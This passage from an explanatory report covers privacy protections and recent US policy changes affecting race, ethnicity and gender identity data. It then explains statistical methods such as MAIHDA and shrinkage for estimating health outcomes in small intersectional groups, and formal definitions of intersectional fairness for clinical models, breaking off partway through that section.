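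The traditional way to protect patients' privacy is small-cell suppression, in which a publisher withholds any count below a threshold. The agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, does not let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10. Hiding one count is often not enough, because readers can work it out from the others. If a table shows 50 patients in total, with 20 and 23 in two of its three groups, the third must contain 7. The publisher then also has to hide the count for a group that was large enough to report.

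Finer categories put more groups below any size threshold. When researchers used 21 ethnic categories in the UK survey, about 144 of the 326 groups that contained anyone had ten people or fewer. With five categories, about 19 of 92 did. A publisher applying the Medicare rule would therefore hide 44% of the detailed groups and 21% of the broad ones.

Someone who combines several sources may still identify people in published data. Internal tests at the US Census Bureau found that linking 2010 census records to commercial datasets could re-identify more than 52 million people, according to *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), an article from Georgetown CCF, a university health policy centre. The Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, which adds a calculated amount of random noise to the data. A true count of 7 might appear as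 5 or 10. Publishers can then release a figure for every group, but an error of 3 matters far more in a group of 7 than in a group of 7,000, so the complaint that noise distorts statistics is strongest for the small groups that intersectional researchers most want to see.

In June 2026 the US government banned the method from the Census Bureau's official statistics. The Department of Commerce's order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes "coarsening", such as rounding numbers or merging categories, the preferred protection and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift but says the remaining methods can reduce published detail, "especially for small geographic areas or population groups".

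Supporters of the ban consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, as Brookings' *What's the noise?* explains. Critics reply that agencies will publish fewer detailed figures instead of making the same figures more accurate. For intersectional groups, the critics have the better argument, because a noisy estimate with a known margin of error is usually more useful than no estimate. The change already affects the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey that health policy researchers rely on. Its 2025 one-year estimates, published on October 29, 2026, were its first since the order (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The Census Bureau plans to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029.

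Agencies can also keep detailed records in secure facilities for approved researchers to analyse. The Census Bureau still permits outside researchers in such facilities to protect their results by other methods, including noise. Secure access preserves some detail for research, but a community organization without an approved researcher must rely on the coarser public tables.

### Who controls the data

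Research can harm a group without identifying any individual. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood it was for diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Removing people's names could not have prevented this harm, because the findings were about the tribe as a whole. The university settled the tribe's legal claims in 2010.

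Indigenous organizations have pressed for authority over data about their communities. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). Under such principles, a community can help choose the categories, decide who may use the data, and refuse a study it considers harmful. Ordinary privacy law gives communities little of this power because it focuses on individuals.

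Working with communities can also improve the data. Almost everyone in the UK survey answered online, but community interviewers met the 324 Roma, Gypsy and Traveller participants face to face. An online form alone might have reached too few of them to show how much their experience differed from other white people's.

Community control of data raises an intersectional problem, because the leaders who decide for a community may not represent its women, disabled people or transgender people. A community can control its data and still be counted in official statistics. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* argues that Native American rights and funding would suffer if the census stopped recording race.

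### US race and ethnicity data in late 2026

Federal agencies in the United States collect race and ethnicity data under Statistical Policy Directive 15, set by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In March 2024, OMB replaced the separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity with a single question that allows several answers (OMB, 2024). It also added a Middle Eastern or North African category; the 1997 standards counted this group as white. Agencies must now collect more detail than the minimum categories unless OMB grants an exemption, which it can do when the burden or privacy risk outweighs the benefit.

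These standards officially "continue to be in effect" (OMB, 2025), but OMB has postponed their deadlines and their future is uncertain. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried the first public confirmation that officials might not use the new categories. Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, said the delay gave agencies more time "while we review". OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their plans. *OMB Delays Agencies' Race and Ethnicity Action Plans to March 2027*, a summary by the law firm NT Lakis, lists September 28, 2029 as the deadline for agencies to bring their data collections into line.

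In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to introduce the new categories in the American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 standards, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. Georgetown CCF describes this as a one-year delay. Until the survey adopts the new categories, its main categories will not distinguish an Iranian American woman from other white women.

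A more drastic proposal followed on September 10, 2026, when the Census Bureau (2026) sought to limit demographic questions in the census held every ten years, arguing that the count should be "colorblind". The rule would prohibit the census from collecting race and ethnicity data, according to *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. The census has recorded race since 1790. The proposal drew more than 108,000 public comments, according to Emarat Al Youm's *لأول مرة منذ 236 عاماً.. غضب في أميركا* (2026), and was still a proposal in mid-November.

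Hospitals could still record race under this rule, and Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) notes that the American Community Survey could still ask about it. But health researchers need population figures to calculate death rates. If 30 people in a group of 60,000 die, the rate is 50 per 100,000. If an outdated estimate puts the group at 50,000, the same 30 deaths give a rate of 60 per 100,000. The American Community Survey is not designed to count the population and uses the census as a benchmark, so its own estimates could become less reliable.

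*Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarizes similar concerns from the writer Paul Starr, who also warns about a plan to end employers' reports on the race and sex of about 50 million workers. Such reports are directly relevant to claims like the one Black women brought against General Motors.

### The removal of gender identity fields

Federal data on gender identity have shrunk sharply. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order stating that the federal government would not recognize transgender, nonbinary and intersex identities, and agencies began removing questions. *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026), from the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, counted about 360 federal data collections that had lost at least one measure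 of sexual orientation or gender identity within a year, including 338 that lost gender identity questions.

Agencies also removed questions about sexual orientation from at least 60 collections, although the order did not explicitly require this. They made 83% of the removals through a procedure for "non-substantive" changes and put very few through the formal public comment process.

Researchers already had few years of national data on sexual orientation and gender identity. The National Health Interview Survey, a major federal health survey, added questions on sexual orientation in 2013 and experimental questions on gender identity only in 2022, according to KFF's *Trump Administration Actions to Curb Data Collection*.

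The removals also affect the standards for patients' medical records. ONC's *USCDI Version 3.1* (June 2025), the federal list of data that health record systems should be able to exchange, removed or updated the items for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the executive order. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy* describes a later proposal that would have dropped sexual orientation, gender identity, pronouns and the name a patient uses from the requirements for certified record software. ONC has since issued its *HTI-5 Final Rule*, which removes and revises certification requirements.

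Hospitals can still ask patients about their gender identity, but without a common standard they are more likely to store the answers differently, which makes it harder for researchers to pool enough patients to study a small group. In the dizziness tests described earlier, describing a patient as a Black transgender woman changed how often language models recommended mental health care. To check whether the same happens to real patients, researchers need each patient's race and gender identity on the same record.

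Deleting a field also does not guarantee that a model will ignore the attribute. *Write It Like You See It* found that clinical notes differ detectably by race and that these differences led models to make different recommendations. If a hospital deletes race from its records but keeps the notes, a model may still treat Black and white patients differently, and the hospital will have lost the easiest way to detect the difference.

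### More categories in the United Kingdom

The 2021 census of England and Wales offered 19 ethnic categories and, for the first time, included voluntary questions on sexual orientation and gender identity. Some UK surveys and electronic health records also hold increasingly detailed ethnicity data. Much of this detail goes unused because health researchers typically use the same five broad ethnic groups. Lam and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience and to comparability with earlier work and the census.

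The gender identity question also shows that a new field can produce misleading data. About 0.5% of respondents indicated that their gender identity differed from their sex registered at birth. Later analysis suggested that some people with limited English had misunderstood the question, and in 2024 the Office for National Statistics gave up the figures' status as accredited official statistics. When a group is this small, mistakes by a tiny share of everyone else can make up much of its count, as with the white patients whom staff misrecorded as Native American. These mistakes would have been most common among recent migrants and some ethnic minorities, so the counts of transgender people within those groups are the least reliable.

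## How do researchers estimate health outcomes across many intersecting groups?

Researchers can estimate health outcomes across many intersectional groups by calculating a separate average for each group, fitting a regression with interaction terms, or using a multilevel regression called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). The choice matters most for small groups. A separate average uses only a group's own members, so a few unusual people can distort it. MAIHDA combines each group's data with the pattern across all groups. This usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it can make a small group with exceptional health look more typical than it is.

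Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, created a practice dataset that resembles a US health survey. Its 33,000 invented people fall into 384 groups, defined by two sexes, three racial and ethnic categories, and four levels each of education, income and age (2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4). The average group has 86 members, but 37 groups have fewer than ten. The outcome is HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes on which higher values are worse.

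### Separate averages and interaction terms

Calculating a separate average for each group requires no assumption about how attributes combine. These averages are also unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples they would centre on the true values. But researchers usually have only one sample, and in a group of eight people chance can move the average a long way. In the practice data, the groups' average HbA1c ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, while the MAIHDA estimates ranged from 34.2 to 48.1. Much of the original spread probably came from chance in the smallest groups.

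A regression with only main effects estimates one effect for each attribute and adds them up. It therefore assumes that the gap between Black and white people, for example, is the same for women as for men. CIHR's *Meet the Methods Series*, in which Canada's health research funder interviews the epidemiologist Greta Bauer, describes intersectional methods as those that let each group have its own outcomes and effects, which a main-effects regression does not do. Adding an interaction term for Black women relaxes the assumption, because the term captures whatever the separate effects of race and sex leave out.

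With 384 groups, a regression that includes every possible interaction has 384 coefficients. Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* that its predictions are identical to the averages calculated separately for each group, so its estimates for small groups are no more reliable than those averages. Researchers often include just one interaction between two attributes instead, and miss any others.

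The full regression can also fail altogether when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone has diabetes. Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, simulated datasets with 192 groups. In one scenario with 2,000 people, the software found a solution for only 17% of the datasets, but with 50,000 people it always found one.

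Despite these problems, most quantitative studies of intersectionality have used simple descriptive figures, main-effects regressions or regressions with interactions, according to *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a 2021 review led by Bauer.

### MAIHDA's two models

Multilevel models are common in research on schools and neighbourhoods, where they separate differences between schools from differences between pupils at the same school. The sociologist Clare Evans proposed in 2015 that researchers treat intersectional groups in the same way. The method has two steps. Model 1 ignores what the groups have in common:

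yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the outcome for person i in group j, β₀ is the overall average across groups, uⱼ is the difference between the group's true average and β₀, and eᵢⱼ is the difference between the person's outcome and the group's true average. The model assumes that both differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The variance of uⱼ, σ²ᵤ, measures how much groups differ from each other, and the variance of eᵢⱼ, σ²ₑ, measures how much people in the same group differ.

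The variance partition coefficient (VPC) is the share of all variation that lies between groups:

VPC = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ)

In the practice data, σ²ᵤ is 9.33 and σ²ₑ is 90.26, so the VPC is 9.4%. The other 90.6% of the variation is among people in the same group, so a person's group is a weak predictor of their HbA1c. Leckie and colleagues report that most studies find a VPC between 1% and 20%.

Gaps between groups can be important even when the VPC is low. Evans and colleagues describe a study of birthweight in which the VPC was only 2.9% for single babies, because birthweight varies for many reasons. Yet the average for the heaviest group was 388 grams above the average for the lightest, enough to matter clinically.

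Model 2 adds the attributes that define the groups:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + βₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Each x is 1 if the group has a particular attribute and 0 if it does not, and each β is the separate effect of that attribute. The term uⱼ is now the difference between the group's true average and the additive prediction, which is the group's interaction. In the practice data, Model 2 describes all 384 groups with 13 coefficients and one between-group variance.

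The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the share of the variation between groups that the separate effects account for:

PCV = (σ²ᵤ in Model 1 − σ²ᵤ in Model 2) / σ²ᵤ in Model 1

In the practice data, σ²ᵤ falls from 9.33 to 0.80, so the PCV is 91%. The other 9% of the variation between groups comes from interactions. A PCV of 100% would mean that the separate effects reproduce every group's average exactly.

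For yes/no outcomes, researchers fit both models to the logarithm of the odds. This version does not estimate variation between individuals, so they usually set σ²ₑ to a standard value of about 3.29.

### How shrinkage works

MAIHDA pulls each group's observed average towards the value the model expects. In Model 1 that value is the overall average, and in Model 2 it is the additive prediction. This is shrinkage. The share of its observed deviation that a group keeps is

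weight = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ / n)

where n is the number of people in the group. The quantity σ²ₑ / n measures how much the group's average would vary by chance from one sample to the next. It gets smaller as the group grows, so large groups keep nearly all of their deviation.

Suppose blood pressure averages 120 overall, with a variance of 5 between groups and 95 within them, and one group averages 126. If the group has 10 members, the weight is 5 / (5 + 95/10), or about 34%. Model 1 keeps about 2 of the 6 extra points and estimates the group's average at 122.1. If the group has 500 members, the weight is 5 / (5 + 95/500), or about 96%, and the estimate is 125.8.

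Model 2 shrinks by a larger proportion because less variation between groups remains. If the PCV is 90%, the between-group variance falls from 5 to 0.5.

| People in the group | Deviation from the overall average kept by Model 1 | Deviation from the additive prediction kept by Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 84% | 34% |
| 500 | 96% | 72% |

With these variances, a group needs 190 members for its own data to get as much weight as the additive prediction. Model 2 is still usually the better choice, because the additive prediction tends to be much closer to a group's true average than the overall average is. Auditors can also apply shrinkage to estimates of a clinical model's error rates.

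Leckie and colleagues illustrate the effect with the reading scores of 5,451 German 15-year-olds in 40 groups. The table shows the four groups of students whose parents had high-status jobs but no university entrance certificate.

| Group | Students | Separate average | Additive prediction | Model 1 estimate | Model 2 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native girls | 8 | 536 | 531 | 512 | 532 |
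| Immigrant girls | 3 | 412 | 489 | 456 | 485 |
| Native boys | 14 | 463 | 505 | 468 | 497 |
| Immigrant boys | 3 | 362 | 463 | 438 | 458 |

The 14 native boys scored 42 points below the additive prediction, but Model 2's estimate for them is only 8 points below it. The smaller gap is more accurate if their low scores were bad luck, but it leaves out most of the problem if boys like these really do struggle. The data are not enough to tell which is true. By chance alone, a group of 14 would have an average score at least 42 points away from its true average about 10% of the time, so a few such misses are to be expected among 40 groups.

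### When does MAIHDA beat separate averages?

Leckie and colleagues used formulas instead of simulations to compare the methods. They judged each estimate by its mean squared error, which combines bias (being wrong in a consistent direction) with variance (changing from sample to sample). Averaging each group separately produces no bias but a lot of variance when a group is small. MAIHDA introduces some bias but greatly reduces the variance.

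In the main example, the VPC is 15%, the PCV is 90% and the group has ten members. Calculating that group's average separately gives a typical error of about 0.29 standard deviations of the outcome. For Model 2, the formulas imply a typical error of about 0.11 standard deviations, averaged over all groups. MAIHDA's advantage is largest when groups are small, the differences between them are modest and the pattern is mostly additive, all of which are common in health research. When every group is large, the methods give nearly the same answers.

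These results assume that Model 2 correctly describes how the data arose, which favours Model 2. Leckie and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that real inequalities usually combine a strong additive pattern with some exceptions. Their argument is reasonable, but simulations by other researchers are a better test.

Mahendran and colleagues simulated populations with a few specific interactions, rather than generating their data from MAIHDA. They compared seven methods, including several that use decision trees, with a plain main-effects regression. The outcome affected 3% of people in some scenarios and 15% in others, and samples ranged from 2,000 to 200,000 people. For each method, they measured how far the estimated rate in each of the 192 groups was from the true rate.

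In small samples, separate averages and the full regression were among the least accurate methods. MAIHDA was the most accurate intersectional method that a researcher could use in practice, but it did no better than the main-effects regression, which ignores interactions. With 2,000 people, the average group had about ten members, and at that size the shrinkage formula makes Model 2 rely almost entirely on the additive prediction. MAIHDA is therefore a safe way to estimate outcomes in very small groups, but researchers can learn little from it about how any one group departs from the additive pattern.

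In large samples, MAIHDA and most of the other intersectional methods beat the main-effects regression. More data cannot correct an assumption that is wrong.

The choice of method also affects results from real surveys. Mahendran and colleagues estimated rates of high blood pressure for 60 groups, using data from 9,576 people in a national US survey. For Black men aged 60 or over who were not poor, the main-effects regression gave 76.5% and MAIHDA gave 65.3%. For poor Hispanic women in the same age group, the figures were 50.5% and 60.3%. Nobody knows the true rates, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is right.

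### Obesity in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research database of about 500,000 volunteers. In *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues (2026) divided about 450,000 of them into 320 groups by sex, age, ethnicity, household income and neighbourhood deprivation. They used three measures of obesity: body mass index (BMI), which is weight relative to height; fat mass index, which counts only fat; and the ratio of waist to height.

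| Measure | VPC | PCV | Share of between-group variation from interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 6.5% | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| Fat mass index | 25.2% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Waist-to-height ratio | 9.1% | 78.0% | 22.0% |

The PCV is a share, so one very large separate effect can raise it without making the interactions any smaller. For fat mass, that effect is sex. Men have so much less body fat than women that sex alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in fat mass between groups, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Measured in percentage terms, the variance from interactions was about three times as large for fat mass as for BMI, although the PCVs could suggest that interactions matter much less for fat mass.

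For BMI, the clearest interactions involved race and sex. Among people under 55 with high incomes in the least deprived neighbourhoods, the additive model predicted that Black people would have a BMI about 1.5 points higher than white people, for both women and men. With interactions included, the gap was 2.2 points for women and 0.4 for men. The overall difference between Black and white participants would not have shown this.

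In Hutchinson and colleagues' study, including interactions lowered the estimate for white women in this bracket from 26.1 to 25.4 and raised the estimate for white men from 26.4 to 27.4. These shifts account for nearly all of the change in both gaps, so the estimates for Black women and Black men hardly moved. The additive prediction may fit these two groups well, or shrinkage may have held their estimates close to it. White participants made up 95% of the sample, and three groups of Black men in the least deprived neighbourhoods had only six to nine members. Given the study's variances, the estimate for a group that small keeps only 10% to 14% of the group's deviation from the additive prediction.

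The usual link between poverty and obesity was reversed in some groups. Low-income Black women in deprived neighbourhoods had the highest predicted BMI, but among Black men in these neighbourhoods, those with higher incomes had higher BMIs. A programme that selected people by low income could miss these men. Of the 320 groups, 79 had a statistically significant interaction for BMI, compared with about 16 expected by chance at the 5% threshold.

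### COVID-19 in Sweden

In *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 morbidity and mortality in Sweden*, Honkaniemi and Juárez (2026) used national registers covering 6,013,145 residents aged 35 to 100. By the end of 2022, 77,844 of them had gone to hospital with COVID-19 and 18,126 had died of it. The researchers formed 108 groups from age, gender, income and place of birth (Sweden, elsewhere in the Global North, or the Global South). For deaths, they used only the 72 groups aged 55 or over, because too few younger people had died.

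The predicted risk of going to hospital differed greatly between groups. It was 0.19% for high-income women aged 35 to 44 born in Sweden and 14.85% for low-income men aged 85 or over born in the Global South.

The VPC was 23.5% for hospital admissions and 45.5% for deaths. The separate effects explained almost all of this variation between groups, with PCVs of 98.0% and 97.3%. Age dominated, as sex did for fat mass. In the model for deaths, the odds for people aged 85 or over were 54 times those for people aged 55 to 64. The much lower percentages in the study's abstract, 0.60% and 2.22%, describe the variation that remained after the model had accounted for the separate effects.

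Honkaniemi and Juárez still found some interactions. Low income raised the risk of death more than expected among men aged 55 to 64, and less than expected among the oldest people from Sweden and the rest of the Global North. They suggest that work may partly explain this, since people with low incomes more often had jobs that exposed them to the virus, and most of the oldest people had retired.

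Their analysis recorded only whether each event happened, because versions of MAIHDA that model timing were lacking. The University of Bristol's guide to the method, *Intersectional MAIHDA*, now lists a MAIHDA study that models when patients in France stop taking antidepressants.

### How far does inequality exceed the sum of its parts?

Most studies find that the variation between groups is largely additive. Leckie and colleagues report that PCVs usually lie between 0.60 and 0.95, which means that 60% to 95% of the variation is additive. Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach*, list 13 published results on outcomes from depression to lung disease, although they did not search for them systematically. Twelve of the PCVs were above 80%, and the exception was a US study of BMI, at 65%. Together with the UK Biobank result, this suggests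 that group differences in body weight may be less additive than those in most health outcomes.

The pattern also appears outside health. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) examined US opinion surveys and found that the separate effects of people's attributes predicted the views of combined groups well. But the squared distance from the population average was 2.5 times as large for groups defined by three attributes as for groups defined by one. Additive effects can therefore leave people with several disadvantages far from everyone else.

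### Differences and ratios

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how researchers compare risks. Suppose the risk of a disease is 1% for young, well-off people, 2% for young, poor people and 5% for old, well-off people. Researchers could reasonably predict the risk for old, poor people in two ways. They could add 1 percentage point for poverty and 4 for old age to the 1% baseline, which gives 6%, or multiply the baseline by two for poverty and by five for old age, which gives 10%.

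If the actual risk is 10%, there is an interaction of 4 percentage points when researchers compare differences, but none when they compare ratios. If it is 6%, there is an interaction only when they compare ratios. If it is 8%, the risk is higher than the 6% expected from the differences and lower than the 10% expected from the ratios, so two researchers could report interactions in opposite directions from the same data.

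For yes/no outcomes, MAIHDA normally adds effects on the log-odds scale, which is equivalent to multiplying odds ratios. Converting the results to percentages afterwards makes them easier to read but does not change what counts as an interaction. Hutchinson and colleagues also analysed the logarithm of BMI, so "additive" in their study refers to percentage changes in BMI, not BMI points.

In the Swedish study, among low-income men born in Sweden, the risk of going to hospital was 4.3 percentage points higher for the oldest than for the youngest. Among low-income men born in the Global South, it was 13.8 points higher. Measured by differences, this is an interaction of 9.5 points, or 95 extra patients for every 1,000 of the oldest men in this second group. Yet the PCV was 98%, because the effects multiplied in a nearly consistent way.

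Differences in risk are usually more useful than ratios for deciding where to send help. If a vaccine halves everyone's risk, it prevents 5 cases per 1,000 people in a group with a 1% risk and 50 per 1,000 in a group with a 10% risk. A health department that looked only at the high PCV might treat age and migration as separate problems and underestimate how many cases it could prevent among people affected by both.

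### Does an additive pattern refute intersectionality?

A 2023 article by Block and colleagues, quoted by Evans and colleagues, concludes that if interactions are zero there is "no empirical support for intersectionality". Evans and colleagues disagree and consider intersectionality a framework for deciding what to study, not a hypothesis to test. In their view, an interaction in a regression describes a pattern in one outcome, in one population, at one time. Black women may face a form of discrimination that nobody else does, even if their blood pressure matches what an additive model predicts.

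This argument is sound, but it also implies that finding an interaction is not evidence for intersectionality, since an additive result does not count against it. MAIHDA can still test narrower claims, such as whether obesity among deprived Black women exceeds what their separate disadvantages predict. A PCV of 98% is good evidence against large, widespread interactions on the scale the researchers used.

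Crenshaw's account also allows for additive effects. The PCV depends on the categories researchers use. In the UK survey of racism, the additive share was higher when Lam and colleagues used more detailed ethnic categories.

### Wilkes and Karimi's critique

In a 2024 commentary, *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, Wilkes and Karimi argued that the method is circular because researchers use race, sex and income to create the groups and then use the same attributes to explain why the groups differ. They considered this a form of collinearity, in which a regression includes variables that duplicate each other, and said that moving the groups to a second level had "displaced rather than erased" the problem. They saw the sharp fall in variance between Model 1 and Model 2 as a warning sign, and recommended ordinary regression with interaction terms.

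Evans and colleagues, who include several of the method's developers, reply that the critique misreads the model. They compare the model to a study of neighbourhoods that includes each neighbourhood's air pollution. Pollution is a fixed property of a neighbourhood, but it may explain a lot or a little of the difference in health between neighbourhoods. Similarly, the attributes that define a group may or may not predict its average health outcome.

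They are right. If the method were circular, the PCV would always be high, but it would be zero in the earlier example, where miss rates of 10% and 30% cancelled out. In that example, the separate effects of race and sex would predict 20% for all four groups and explain none of the differences. High PCVs are therefore a finding about health inequalities rather than a product of the method.

Another objection is harder to dismiss. Wilkes and Karimi doubt that it makes sense to divide the effects of race and gender into additive and interactive parts, when intersectionality holds that each shapes the other. Evans and colleagues agree that the division has no causal meaning. They use it only to describe whether a gap is similar across groups, and they note that ordinary regression with interactions makes the same division. But readers can easily take "73% additive" to mean that racism and sexism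 mostly work separately, which the statistics do not show.

In 2020, the researchers who later ran the simulations questioned MAIHDA. They changed their minds about its accuracy after seeing the results, but Mahendran and colleagues still described the interpretation of its two parts as contested.

### What shrinkage can hide

If the true average of the group of ten in Leckie and colleagues' example were half a standard deviation worse than the additive prediction, the group would be at a serious disadvantage. But Model 2 keeps only 15% of the deviation, so its estimate of that deviation would average less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The PCV would not reveal the problem either. Evans and colleagues point out that if 383 of 384 groups fit the additive pattern, the exception barely affects a summary of them all.

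According to Leckie and colleagues' formulas, the separate average becomes more accurate than Model 2 once a group of ten is about a third of a standard deviation away from the additive prediction. If interactions follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, fewer than 1 group in 100 would be that far away. But this assumption is least convincing in the cases that most concern intersectional researchers. A rule or practice that harms only one group, such as the hiring record that left Black women at General Motors exposed to layoffs, could push that group much further from the additive prediction than a normal distribution would suggest.

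The smallest groups are often also the most marginalized, so shrinkage does not affect everyone equally. In the Swedish study, some of the smallest groups seemed to have the highest risks, and Honkaniemi and Juárez acknowledge that they may have underestimated the differences. Researchers can also mistake chance deviations for real interactions if they fit MAIHDA by maximum likelihood, the quicker of the two common methods, because it tends to understate the uncertainty in each group's estimate. Leckie and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for this reason.

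Leckie and colleagues accept that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about overall accuracy may prefer separate averages. Researchers can also publish both these averages and the model's estimates. Evans and colleagues recommend a table that gives every group's size, observed average and final estimate, and divides the estimate into its additive and interactive parts. Such a table would show, for example, that a group of 14 boys averaged 463 and that the model's estimate for them was 497. If earlier evidence suggests that a particular combination matters, and there are enough data, researchers can give it its own interaction term so that the model does not shrink its effect.

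For groups of six or nine people, the only real remedy is to recruit more members. Given the variances in the UK Biobank study, a group needs about 54 members before its own BMI data carry as much weight as the additive prediction.

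## How is fairness defined when a patient belongs to several groups at once?

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of fairness for patients who belong to more than one group. Each definition specifies a quantity to compare, such as the rate of missed disease, and a rule for combining the comparisons across groups. These rules differ sharply in how much weight they give very small groups. Depending on the definition, a 50-point gap that affects one patient in a thousand can count as less serious or far more serious than a one-point gap that affects one in five.

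Every definition also needs a list of groups to compare. Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect model can be fair to every possible set of patients, because one such set consists of the patients it got wrong. The usual solution is to list the combinations of a few chosen attributes. The list gets longer if it includes groups that leave some attributes open, such as women over 65 of any race. With five two-valued attributes, it grows from 32 groups to 242.

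### Subgroup fairness

Under Kearns and colleagues' definition, a model is fair if every group g on the list satisfies

(share of patients in g) × |rate in g − overall rate| ≤ γ

The rate can be the share of patients the model flags, and the auditor chooses the tolerance γ. The gap between a group's rate and the whole population's rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population, must stay below γ.

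Suppose a model flags 60% of all patients. It flags 10% of group A, which makes up 0.1% of patients, and 59% of group B, which makes up 20%. Multiplying each group's share of patients by its gap from the overall rate gives group A a score of 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.0005 and group B a score of 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the one-point gap counts as four times as bad as the 50-point gap. With a tolerance of 0.001, the auditor would object to the treatment of group B but not group A. No group can score more than its share of patients, so at this tolerance any group that makes up less than 0.1% of patients passes whatever the model does.

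For false-positive rates, a group's weight is the share of all patients who belong to the group and do not have the disease. For false-negative rates, it is the share who belong to the group and have the disease, which can be tiny. If a group makes up 2% of patients and 5% of its members have the disease, its weight for false-negative rates is 0.1%.

Kearns and colleagues include the weight because an auditor can estimate the weighted gap accurately for a huge number of groups at once, which is impossible for the unweighted gap when some groups have only a few members. The score also measures how many people the model treats differently. In a population of 100,000, the gaps for groups A and B correspond to 50 and 200 patients. But small groups then count for little because of their size, much as the statistics on Black women did in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*.

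### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to the weight because it discounts minorities. Their alternative, differential fairness, requires that for every pair of groups i and j, and every possible output y of the model,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

No group may be more than e^ε times as likely as another to get any particular result. If ε is 0, all groups get each result at the same rate. The definition extends the "80% rule", a US guideline under which hiring one group at less than 80% of another's rate is evidence of discrimination under Title VII, the law in the General Motors case. A ratio of 80% corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

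The formula for ε does not include group size. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a model gives a positive result to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The ratio is 8, so ε is 2.08 whatever the minority's size, but the subgroup fairness score falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to 0.007 when it is 1%.

As with error rates, a model that is fair across full combinations of attributes is also fair across any smaller set of them, here with the same ε. An auditor therefore needs to check only the 32 groups defined by every attribute, not all 242.

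A drawback of ratios is that they are very sensitive to differences in the rarer result. In another of Foulds and colleagues' examples, a university admits 93% of applicants in the most successful combination of race and gender and 69% in the least successful. The ratio of admission rates is only 1.35, but the rejection rates are 7% and 31%, a ratio of 4.5, and ε is 1.51 because it is calculated from the larger ratio. Similarly, a model that flags 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another has the same ε as a model that flags 30% and 60%, though the second difference affects 300 times as many people in groups of equal size.

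Very small groups also cause problems. If a model flags nobody in a group of five, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number, α, to the count of each result. With α = 1, the group of five counts as having 1 flag among 7 people, or 14%. If the model flags 5% of everyone else, the group's adjusted rate is nearly three times theirs, even though it had no flags. This form of shrinkage pulls the rate towards 50% instead of towards a plausible rate for the group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* notes that with many attributes, the choice of α determines the result.

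### Worst-group performance

A simpler approach is to find the group for which the model performs worst:

worst-group sensitivity = the minimum of sensitivity(g) over all groups g

Auditors often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups instead of the result for the worst-served group alone. The two measures can lead to different decisions, because a hospital can close the gap by making the model worse for the best-served group, but it can improve the worst-served group's result only by finding more disease in that group.

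In the glaucoma audit mentioned earlier, Souligne and Subbian found that the model flagged 78% of the white women who went on to have surgery, 72% of the Black men, 66% of the Black women and 45% of the white men. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 33 percentage points, compared with 8 when patients were grouped by race alone and 17 by gender alone. Few auditors would expect white men to have the lowest rate.

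This approach gives a group of ten the same weight as a group of 10,000. The smaller group is much more likely to have an extreme rate by chance, so when there are many groups, the one that looks worst is often just small. Souligne and Subbian dropped groups with fewer than 20 people for this kind of reason. Their audit, like many others, therefore weighted all groups equally except the smallest, which it left out.

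### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare the make-up of two populations. For a clinical model, these can be the patients it flags and the patients it does not:

MSD = the maximum of |P(g | flagged) − P(g | not flagged)| over all groups g

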